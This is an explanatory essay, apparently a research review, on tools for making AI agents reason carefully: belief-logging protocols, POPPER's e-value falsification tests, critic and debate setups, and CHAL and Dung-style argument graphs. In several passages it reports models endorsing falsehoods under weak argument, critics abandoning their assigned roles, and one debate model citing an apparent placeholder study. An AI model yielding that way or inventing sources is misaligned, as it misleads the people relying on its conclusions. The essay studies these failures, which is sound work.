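Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions that required an agent to work out which crystal structure a particular computer model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and to explain the pattern. In one case, the agent gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which it also rejected after the probability fell to 0.18. The log records both failures, which an ordinary final report might well omit.

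The researchers compared the agent that follows the protocol with one that plans, acts and then revises its plan. Each agent ran three times on GPT-5.5, with the same goal and computational tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. For the agent that follows the protocol, 78% of the moves that followed a piece of evidence were belief updates.

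This result is less impressive than it looks, because only one of the agents had a tool for recording beliefs. The protocol combines attaching evidence and changing the probability into a single action, so updates had to follow evidence. The planning agent may have revised its beliefs without reporting it. The comparison shows that the protocol makes an agent record its beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the agent reaches better answers, because the researchers did not compare the answers.

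The probabilities are also the agent's own judgments. No formula connects them to the evidence, and the agent certifies its own tests. Across all three crystal tasks, every hypothesis with an initial probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may have been less strict with those it rated highly.

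The rules also don't require the agent to estimate how probable the evidence would be under a rival explanation, a gap that matters most for a case like the speed limit. An agent could attach the fall in crashes to "the limit worked", raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.85 and mark it as supported. It could then do the same for "traffic fell", using the same evidence. Every step would be in the log, but neither verdict would be justified. An auditor could still spot the problem, which a reader of an ordinary memo can't do.

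The protocol requires a capable model. GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run on average and settled all of them. GPT-4.1, a much older model, proposed four, and in one run it did its calculations without linking the results to any hypothesis.

### Tests that try to refute a hypothesis

A statistical test can replace some of the agent's judgment. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. POPPER instead tries to refute the null hypothesis, the claim that the supposed relationship does not exist.

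One agent identifies something that must be true if the null hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. This agent sees the column names in the available datasets but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on its result. A checker then discards tests that are not relevant enough to the main hypothesis. Another agent writes and runs the code for the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

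POPPER may run several tests before it reaches a verdict, and that creates a problem. An agent that keeps testing until something looks significant will eventually succeed by luck. So the system converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The paper's worked example implies that κ is 0.5, which simplifies the formula to e = 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

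An e-value works like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, and a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything each time has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching £10. POPPER therefore multiplies its e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will tolerate. For a rate of 10%, the product has to reach 10. The chance of a false positive is at most α no matter when testing stops.

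In the worked example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and found nothing (p = 1.0, e = 0.5). The next found that the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes (p = 0.0088, e = 5.33), which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. A later test of rare genetic variants gave p = 0.00047, or an e-value of about 23. Another test had failed to run, and the published product of 30.78 makes sense only if the system gave the failed test an e-value of 0.5. The product is well above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

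Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, with a tolerated false-positive rate of 10%. Its actual rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and it confirmed between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Combining the p-values by a standard older method instead gave false-positive rates of 17% to 31%. Nine computational biologists who attempted one of the sets did about as well as POPPER and took nearly ten times as long, though nine people are too few to show that they and POPPER are equally good. The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now very old. A weaker model of the same generation, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a false-positive rate of 78% on one set, so the mathematics does not protect against an agent that designs or runs its tests badly.

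To create false hypotheses, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets, which destroys every relationship in the data. The false-positive rates therefore show how often POPPER accepts a hypothesis because of coincidence, but not how often it would accept the wrong cause for a real relationship, such as a new speed limit as the cause of a fall in crashes that came from lighter traffic.

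In principle, the design handles such cases through its first assumption, that every test must examine something the null hypothesis implies. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the limit had no effect on crashes. This doesn't imply that crashes stayed level, because traffic may have changed. A test for any fall in crashes therefore breaks the assumption, and multiplying the results of several such tests would only produce a large number in favour of the wrong conclusion. A better test asks whether crashes fell more on streets with the new limit than on similar streets that kept the old one.

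Without the checker that screens POPPER's tests, false positives rose to between 13% and 34%. The checker is also a language model, and it rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied, compared with 77% for human raters. About 17% of the POPPER errors analyzed came from tests that broke the assumption.

### The case for discriminating experiments

POPPER works with existing data. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this isn't enough. They contrast data analysis with coding, where an agent can run its program, see it fail and discard it, so each attempt leaves fewer candidates. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can keep changing the statistical model, the sample or the adjustments, and each change can produce another plausible explanation. In their view, only new measurements for which the rival explanations predict different results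 will reduce the number of explanations.

In one example, two agents analyzed data from an American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no such link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second reported a change of practically zero.

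The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest, because the second agent reported its estimate per single unit. On the first agent's scale, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first one found. Still, a reader who saw only "significant" in one memo and "no association" in the other would draw opposite conclusions from them, even though each memo would match its data.

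Fa and Culjak want every claim of this kind to come with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to have the excuse that such attempts take time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attack it just as easily. They would treat a claim as a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

The first demand is easier to accept than the second, because ordinary records can also distinguish between rival explanations. In the calculation above, the crash totals of neighbouring cities cut the odds by a factor of six, although they did not come from an experiment.

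Fa and Culjak are right that reanalysing the same 360 crashes would not have helped, and that experiments have an advantage over records. If the city had chosen at random which streets got the new limit first, traffic, weather and police practice would have affected both groups of streets about equally. The comparison would have dealt even with rival explanations that nobody had thought of.

### When the evidence does not decide

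Sometimes a comparison favours neither explanation. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts arguments from a set of documents and divides them into Toulmin's parts. A person and a language model can then work on the arguments together, but the model's suggested changes take effect only if the person accepts them. To compare claims, the system builds a table modelled on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), with the evidence that best distinguishes the claims at the top. The user can overrule the model's entries or set aside a source to see what depends on it.

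In one demonstration, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters two judgments, that it can and that it cannot, and compares them against five public reports. Much of the evidence describes conditions consistent with both judgments, such as America's reliance on China and its lack of refining capacity. Evidence that the country is vulnerable now doesn't show that it will still be vulnerable in five years, nor does a list of possible remedies show that anyone can build them in time.

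The analyst therefore reports that the documents do not settle the question and that the answer depends on how fast America and its allies can expand processing and magnet production. Increases in either become the milestones to watch, as in Heuer's step 8. An ordinary summary of the same documents could have cited every sentence correctly and still presented the vulnerability as support for "cannot".

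*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a general rule for such cases. A system should commit to an explanation only when that explanation's score passes a threshold that depends on the stakes. Below the threshold, it should present the competing explanations, their plausibility and the evidence that would decide between them. The proposal is conceptual, but it fits the speed-limit case well. At odds of 1 to 2, the council might reasonably keep the limit for another year while it counts traffic. A ministry that wants to lower limits nationwide should wait for better evidence.

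Vink and colleagues devised the magnet scenario themselves, so it shows what GroundWork can do but not how well it usually works. They also demonstrated the system to four professionals from their own networks: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each had one session of about an hour and was asked for reactions. All four found the system relevant to their work. But the study did not compare GroundWork with another tool or measure whether anyone reached better conclusions, so it cannot show that the table improves judgment.

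The interviews revealed a weakness in any table that counts items for and against a claim. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings. The immunologist gave little weight to papers that were not yet peer-reviewed. Two items on the same side can deserve very different weight, and the experts wanted to decide that weight themselves.

The table also compares only the claims that somebody has entered, so it leaves Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives unsolved.

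## Assigning a critic to attack the analysis

Someone else may think of an explanation that the analyst missed, such as a change in how the police record injuries. In adversarial critique, a model or person assigned to attack the analysis reads the draft and raises objections. A good critic of the speed-limit answer would ask whether traffic fell, or whether the earlier year was unusually bad.

### Four kinds of critic

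Critics differ mainly in how much they share with the author.

| Critic | What it shares with the author |
|---|---|
| Self-critique: the same model rereads its draft in the same conversation | Its training, its sources and everything it has written so far |
| A second copy of the same model, started afresh | Its training and usually its sources |
| A different model | Much of the same public text and sometimes its sources |
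| A person | Often only the draft and its sources |

A critic's usefulness also depends on its access to evidence. A critic given only the press release can raise the question of traffic, but it needs a search tool to find the traffic count.

Most experiments with models use a related arrangement called multi-agent debate. Several models, often copies of one model, answer the same question separately. They then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, so each is both author and critic. The questions usually have short answers that researchers can grade, which makes debate easier to study than criticism of a memo.

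### What a new role can change

A model continuing a draft that credits the speed limit is likely to write a sentence supporting that claim. It is more likely to mention traffic volumes if it is told to list a traffic engineer's objections. The model has the same information in both cases, but the role affects what it includes. Assigning a critic could therefore help a good deal, since models sometimes leave out a right answer they could have given.

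Assigning a model the role of critic doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. Copies of a model have learned from the same text in the same way, so they tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors). Suppose the author and the critic each overlook a serious objection 40% of the time. Both miss it 16% of the time if their oversights are independent, but 40% of the time if the critic overlooks exactly what the author overlooked, in which case the critic catches none of the author's oversights.

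Copies of a model can give very similar answers. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to a question from Qwen-2.5-7B in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, they got only 1.45 different answers on average. Some of this agreement is harmless, because copies should agree on easy questions. But the paper cites evidence that training models to be more helpful reduces the variety of their answers.

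A model from another developer probably shares fewer errors with the author. But it was trained on much of the same web text, so it may well share a popular misconception about speed limits.

### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

Organisations used assigned critics long before language models existed. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of their own view. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found the same benefit for groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

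The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two others also preferred a low amount. In some groups, another person argued for a high amount. Participants were led to believe either that this person really held that view or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were pre-programmed and identical in both conditions.

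Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed ways to support their original view rather than exploring others. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and varied whether people knew the advocate's real position. People who faced a sincere dissenter did better than those who faced any version of the devil's advocate.

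The arguments were the same, so the difference must have come from how the listeners took them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that they cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

These findings are consistent if an assigned critic is better than no critic and a sincere one is better still. It is less clear how they apply to models. A model told to object is always playing a role, and these experiments did not test whether an author model responds differently to objections labelled as sincere. The closest thing to a sincere dissenter is probably a model that reached a different answer by itself before seeing the draft. The result may apply more directly to human readers. A memo that ends with a devil's advocate's objections could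 make them more confident in its conclusion without making them think about traffic.

### Why debate may leave beliefs unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate among five copies of a model with a simple vote, in which the copies answer separately and the most common answer wins. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and the vote averaged 76.9%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Longer debates usually did worse. When every Qwen copy could read all the others' answers, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

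The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in the correct answer is that answer's share of the total:

p = weight on the correct answer ÷ total weight

The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share. In every round, it reads the answers of the agents it can see, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer for each agent that gave it. If those agents' average belief in the correct answer equals the agent's own, then

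E[pₜ | weights after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

Here E means the average over all the answers the agents might give in the next round. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

For example, suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.6. It reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct. On average, three are correct and two are wrong, which makes the weights 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five are correct and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong, but the expected belief after the round is still 0.6.

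A vote does better because it combines independent answers. If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the correct one of two answers, the majority is correct about 68% of the time. Debate makes the agents more alike, so a vote taken afterwards combines less independent information. If they always agreed after debating, their shared answer would be correct only 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a traffic count showing a 20% drop has no more effect than a bare "I disagree". The result shows that repeated exchanges are not enough and that something has to favour the correct answer, but it does not show that good objections are useless.

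Choi and colleagues tested this by locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. On logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance. When they instead nudged agents towards the majority's answer, Qwen's average rose to at most 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

They also gave the copies roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and economist, but this was evidently not enough to make debate reliably better than the vote. The vote still scored higher than the best debate on grade-school maths (93.7% to 89.0%), while the best debate scored higher on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%).

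### When debate beats a vote

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats voting. The two are compatible because they make different assumptions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that a small change in assumptions can alter the result. In its model, each agent still uses the count of answers, but also its own private critique of the discussion. If training makes that critique favour the correct answer, the agent's belief in that answer tends to rise.

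Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn the question into an accounting identity:

gain over voting = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which some agent starts with the correct answer but the vote is wrong, and R is how often debate corrects the answer to these questions. N is the share on which no agent starts with the correct answer, and I is how often debate produces it. V is the share on which the vote is already correct, and L is how often debate changes the answer to a wrong one.

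Suppose H is 10%, N is 20% and V is 70%. If debate rescues half of H, finds the answer to 5% of N and spoils 5% of V, the answers that were already correct, accuracy rises by 5 + 1 − 3.5 = 2.5 percentage points. If it spoils 10% of V instead, accuracy falls by 1 point. A critic therefore has to be careful when most analyses are sound, because it could spoil more of them than it could repair.

A correct minority answer helps little if nobody recognises it. On one set of maths problems, H was between 3.3% and 6.3% for four groups of OLMo-3-7B agents, but all four groups did worse after debating.

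Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the content of an argument. They kept the question and the candidate answers fixed and changed only what an agent read from its peers. Three short messages supporting the correct answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The models could have just been counting how many peers supported each answer, so in another test they removed the answers from the peers' reasoning. Correct reasoning still moved both models tested further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length did, on both sets of questions. The models are small, but the result is good evidence that they do more than count votes.

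Two of these projects increased the variety of starting answers. Zhao and colleagues made slightly altered versions of a model and chose ones that got different questions right, which added about 1 to 2 points over ordinary debate. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers from Qwen and started the debate with the five most varied, which raised the share of questions with a correct answer among the five from 79% to 91%. They also trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and consider each other's confidence. With both changes, their eight published results averaged about 2.4 points higher than voting. In ordinary debates, however, the variety of starting answers alone barely predicted later improvement, with a correlation of only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

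A lone critic also has to withstand the majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents who started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, results varied much more between models, and weaker models had trouble judging which opinions were well argued. If three copies of a model have accepted the council's explanation, adding one critic to the discussion may not change their conclusion.

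### Critics that stop criticising

A model told to attack a claim may defend it instead. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this with TRUST, a system that rates political statements. TRUST assigns one model to criticise each statement, another to be neutral and another to interpret it charitably. Each test used 30 English statements, with five texts per statement. The models had fact-checks to work from, and Mistral Large classified the position each text actually took.

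In the critical role, Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored each statement's factual quality. Its text was critical in every run where it gave the lowest score, in 78% of runs where it gave the next lowest, and in none of the 54 runs where it gave a positive score. Some agreement is unsurprising because the score and the text came from the same run.

A critic is right not to attack a statement that is simply true. But the speed-limit answer would also do well on a fact-check, so a critic that treats a good result as approval of the whole answer will miss the unsupported inference.

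Models assigned to defend a statement can also fail to keep to their role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the charitable role in 39% of its texts and Mistral Large in 67%. When Claude left the role, it attacked the statement about 62% of the time, whereas Mistral did so about 31% of the time and otherwise became neutral. Mistral's lead may be partly an artefact, because it classified its own texts and models tend to favour their own output.

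### Objections that miss

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) studied critics that keep objecting. One instance of a model describes a case that a definition gets wrong, another instance repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats. For the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", a model proposed a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun. All five human raters accepted this counterexample because poker is still a game. Another model attacked a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The raters rejected that counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

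The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. In 96 of the 108 instances where a rater and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. The raters often disagreed with one another, so 32% is only a rough guide to how many objections were valid. It is much clearer that Opus accepted more than the raters did, which suggests that a model deciding which objections to act on will act on too many.

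In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three developers, the definitions' rated accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Valid counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, but the instructions required a new one every round, and another model then revised the definition to deal with it. A memo revised this way would probably collect caveats about mild winters and school holidays without better establishing whether the limit worked.

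The study does not settle whether a different model makes a better critic. When Opus attacked and repaired its own definitions, it judged 36% of its counterexamples valid, compared with 21% in the mixed chains. But the mixed chains included weaker models and ran for five times as many rounds.

### Authors that give way

A bad objection does little harm if the author rejects it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would hold on to five plain truths, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some challenges appealed to friendship or trust, and others pointed out that a model learned everything from data it cannot check. None offered evidence against the fact being challenged.

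Every model in the study endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement in response to at least one line of argument. Several of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship and gave way only after longer arguments about what a model can know. The study counts a model as having yielded if it did so in any of five runs, so the results show that models yield but not how often.

The argument about training data should not have worked. It applies equally to everything a model says, so an author can keep the claim that the Earth is round without answering the argument, on the default-and-challenge view.

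Models can give in to an argument this weak, so an author's agreement is poor evidence that the critic was right. If the model drops its conclusion about the speed limit after a challenge, it may have recognised a good objection or just failed to think of a reply. Having a third party decide would help, though it could make mistakes too.

### Criticism that names the flaw

The best evidence for specific criticism concerns questions about causes. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, study models that confuse two probabilities:

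P(crashes fall | limit lowered) and P(crashes fall | do(limit lowered))

The left-hand probability describes what happens in cities that lowered their limits, while the right-hand one describes what would happen if someone lowered the limit regardless of the city's circumstances. The two can differ if cities tend to act after an unusually bad year, because a bad year makes both a new limit and a later fall in crashes more likely. A common cause like this is called a confounder.

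Chang and Geng gave six models 1,360 scenarios in which the answer suggested by correlation is wrong. When a model made a mistake, they either asked "Are you sure?" or gave it a critique that pointed out a flaw in its causal reasoning, such as failing to consider a confounder. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its mistakes after the question and 91% after the critique. GPT-5.2 corrected 25% and 78%.

These critics had a large advantage because their critiques drew on the benchmark's own explanations and told the model that it was wrong. In a fairer test, the critic saw the model's reasoning but not the correct answer, and did not hint that there was an error. GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 56% of its mistakes when the critique discussed causes and 35% when it did not.

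Telling a model that it is wrong can also make it abandon a correct answer. GPT-5.2 originally got about 1,310 scenarios right and 50 wrong. Chang and Geng report a false-correction rate of 8% for the critique behind the headline figures. Using that critique on every answer would fix about 39 mistakes and spoil about 105 correct answers. The version without the hint spoiled none in about 300 tests. A critic should therefore point to the unchecked assumption without saying that the conclusion is false.

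Causal language may matter less for newer models. In a larger test, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% of its mistakes after a causal critique and 52.8% after an equally long critique without causal terms. GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9% and 74.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both critiques led to more corrections than asking "Are you sure?", but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the set-up. After that question, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 5% of its mistakes in this test, 31% in the main one and 53% in another.

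With Self-Refine, a standard method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without guidance, GPT-4 Turbo corrected only 15% of its mistakes. In the same test, it corrected 53% when asked "Are you sure?" and 64% with causal critique. Forceful critique did more harm than good to some weaker models, including GPT-3.5.

The choice of scenarios favours the method. The simple correlational answer is wrong in every scenario, so a critic that always urges the model to look for confounders will push it in the right direction each time. This may also help explain why the version without the hint did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones. A harder test would include cities where the lower limit did cause the fall, to see whether the critic led the model to abandon a correct conclusion.

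### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence most directly supports making objections specific. Chang and Geng's critiques worked better than expressing general doubt, and the models in Zhao and colleagues' study responded to good reasoning even when it came without an answer. "Did traffic fall on streets that kept the old limit?" is specific enough for an author to investigate, unlike "Correlation is not causation".

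Having the critic form its own answer before it reads the draft has weaker support. Varied starting answers improved debates by only a few points, mostly with small models, and Nemeth studied sincere dissent in people, not models. The critic and the author also need to be capable enough to tell a good argument from a bad one, since weaker models did worse in several of these studies.

The case for using another developer's model rests mainly on the reasonable expectation that it will share fewer errors. None of these experiments compared a different model of equal ability with a fresh copy of the original, or a person with a model as the critic of a model's memo. There is little evidence that giving the critic a job title or an instruction to attack helps by itself.

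The number of rounds should be small, because definitions stopped improving after about two rounds and longer debates often did worse. Letting the critic report that it found no serious objection also seems sensible, though these studies did not test this.

For the speed-limit memo, a reasonable critic would be a capable model from another developer, with its own access to traffic and hospital records. It would answer the resident's question before seeing the draft, then raise a few specific objections and attach any records it found.

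## Structured rebuttal, verdicts and records

If a critic objects that traffic fell, the author in a free discussion can answer a different point, add a vague caveat or drop the conclusion without explanation, and a later reader can't tell whether the objection was sound. A structured exchange makes this harder. Each objection has to name the statement or step it attacks, and the author has to reply to that particular objection with a rebuttal. An adjudicator (a model, a person or a fixed rule) then decides whether the objection or the rebuttal prevails. The verdict has a consequence set in advance, such as lowering the author's confidence in the attacked statement.

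Nothing favoured the correct answer in the debates covered by Choi and colleagues' theorem. Verdicts could favour it, but only if the adjudicator is usually right.

### How CHAL stores and revises a belief

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a detailed system of this kind, the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language (CHAL). Giovannelli and Kent built it for questions such as whether free will exists, where they think better reasoning could in principle overturn any position.

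Each model in a CHAL debate keeps its position in a belief object, a structured file with seven kinds of entry: a thesis, definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, known objections and open questions. Every claim must list the entries it depends on, spell out the steps from those entries to its conclusion, and include at least one prediction that could turn out false. This format makes it harder to leave a warrant unstated.

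Definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims each have a strength between 0 and 1, which the model chooses as its probability that the entry is right. No entry can be stronger than the weakest entry it depends on. The software then calculates the strength of the thesis from the n claims still standing:

thesis strength = average claim strength × n ÷ (n + 1)

In the speed-limit memo, the crash figures might have a strength of 0.95, and the assumption that nothing else changed might have a strength of 0.6. The causal claim depends on both, so its strength can be at most 0.6. If it is the only claim, the thesis has a strength of at most 0.3.

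The last part of the formula makes a thesis stronger when it has several claims behind it, but padding can have the same effect. A thesis with a single claim of 0.8 has a strength of 0.4. Adding a weaker claim of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.65 but raises the thesis's strength to 0.43. CHAL's revision prompts suggest adding only claims at or above the current average, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

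Each round of debate has four stages:

1. Every model challenges the others' beliefs. A challenge must name its target and say whether it attacks a premise, the conclusion or the step between them. The last two match Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters.
2. The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers.
3. The adjudicator, a separate model with no position of its own, decides the exchange.
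4. The models revise their beliefs.

The adjudicator gives each side one score for logic and another for ethics, and combines them using weights that the user chooses:

score = (logic weight × logic score) + (ethics weight × ethics score)

The weights add up to 1. The user also sets a threshold, τ. The challenge succeeds if the challenger's score is at least τ higher than the defender's, and the rebuttal succeeds if the defender's score is at least τ higher than the challenger's. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

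Suppose a challenger attacks "nothing else changed" with a traffic count that shows a 20% drop, and the defender replies only that the council is confident. The adjudicator scores the challenger's logic at 0.8 and the defender's at 0.4. If only logic counts and the threshold is 0.2, the challenge succeeds. But suppose the adjudicator also scores ethics, and gives the challenger 0.4 and the defender 0.8, because lower speed limits protect pedestrians. If logic and ethics have equal weight, both sides total 0.6 and the exchange is unresolved, although the traffic evidence is the same.

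After a successful challenge, the defender must weaken at least one entry and add the objection to its list, but can't yet mark it as fully answered. If the defender lowers the assumption from 0.6 to 0.2, the software lowers the causal claim to at most 0.2 and the thesis to 0.1. An unresolved exchange adds an open question. A successful rebuttal raises the attacked entry's strength by 0.02, up to 0.15 above its starting value. This is the only way a model can raise an existing entry's strength, so it can't restore its confidence just by restating its case.

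### What changed the verdicts in CHAL

In their main experiment, Giovannelli and Kent used o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, in every role. An "Empiricist", who demands evidence from observation, debated free will with a "Supernaturalist", who also accepts faith and revelation. They ran ten five-round debates in each of three settings, which differed only in what the adjudicator scored. Every debate started from the same opening beliefs. The ethics system was Kant's, which judges by universal duties.

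| What the adjudicator scored | Debates the Empiricist won | Debates the Supernaturalist won | Challenges that succeeded | Exchanges left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 58.6% | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 63.7% | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 13.5% | 73.2% |

The last row adds up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie. Giovannelli and Kent overstate the result when they write that the outcome "reverses entirely" under ethics alone. Both theses finished those debates with the same average strength, 0.52, and the Supernaturalist won only on a points system that counts exchanges won and lost. The models argued mostly about logic, so an adjudicator that scored only ethics could rarely decide between them. Under logic alone, however, the Supernaturalist's thesis fell from 0.53 to 0.35.

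Some of the verdicts are sensible. In one exchange, the Supernaturalist cited research suggesting that a brain signal seen before decisions is random noise, and inferred that this leaves room for undetermined choices. The Empiricist objected that noise in the signal doesn't show that choices are undetermined. The adjudicator agreed, because other processes could still determine the choice. The Supernaturalist had left out a premise, much as the council does.

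In another exchange, the Empiricist claimed that people have free will in the sense that they respond to reasons, and successfully defended this against a charge of circular reasoning. Part of its evidence was a field study by "Doe et al. (2020)", which looks like a placeholder rather than a real citation. The verdict did not cover the citation, because the objection was about circularity and CHAL's procedure has no step for looking up sources. Under CHAL's rules, successfully defending a claim also slightly strengthens the evidence for it, so winning this exchange would have made the doubtful study count for more.

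None of the experiments compared CHAL's conclusions with known answers. Giovannelli and Kent use "truth" to mean the most defensible position, and they regard the adjudicator's influence as intended. Their results show that an adjudicator's standards can decide a debate, but not that the debate improves anyone's conclusions.

### Attack graphs

CHAL's adjudicator decides one exchange at a time, but objections can depend on one another. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for working out which arguments survive when many of them conflict. It uses a graph that leaves out the arguments' content. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second.

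The speed-limit case might have four:

- A: The new limit cut injury crashes by 20%.
- B: Traffic fell, so crashes would have fallen anyway. (Attacks A.)
- C: The traffic counters show no fall. (Attacks B.)
- D: The counters were out of service. (Attacks C.)

An argument is "in" if every argument attacking it is "out". It is "out" if at least one argument attacking it is "in". Nothing attacks D, so D is in. That puts C out, which puts B in, which puts A out.

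| Arguments raised so far | Status of the council's claim (A) |
|---|---|
| A | In |
| A and B | Out |
| A, B and C | In |
| A, B, C and D | Out |

The verdict reverses with each new objection. If nobody mentions that the counters were out of service, the calculation ends at the third row and the council's claim stands.

The same calculation works for graphs of any size. For a set of arguments S, let F(S) be all the arguments that S defends, meaning that for every attacker of such an argument, some member of S attacks that attacker. Start with the empty set, ∅, and apply F until nothing changes:

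F(∅) = {D}

F({D}) = {B, D}

F({B, D}) = {B, D}

Dung called the final set the grounded extension. "Grounded" has a different meaning here, and an argument can belong to the set without any source supporting it.

Some arguments are undecided, meaning neither in nor out. If two equally good traffic studies contradict each other, each attacks the other and both are undecided. If the council's claim depends on which study is right, it is undecided too. This matches Pollock's advice about the two friends who disagree about the rain.

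Because B is an undercutting defeater, the label "out" means that the council's argument has failed, not that the limit didn't work. B is "in" because its only attacker is out, even though the counters weren't working and nobody knows whether traffic fell. An analyst could attack B with a fifth argument, that no one has measured a fall in traffic. That would put B out and the council's claim back in, although nobody has shown that traffic held steady either. The result depends on which side has to produce evidence, and the person drawing the graph has to decide that.

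### Who draws the graph

Once a graph is fixed, a simple program can label it without error. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does not use the language model for this step. A user describes a rule in plain English, the model translates it into formal notation, and the user approves or rejects the translation. An ordinary program then finds the arguments and attacks and computes the labels.

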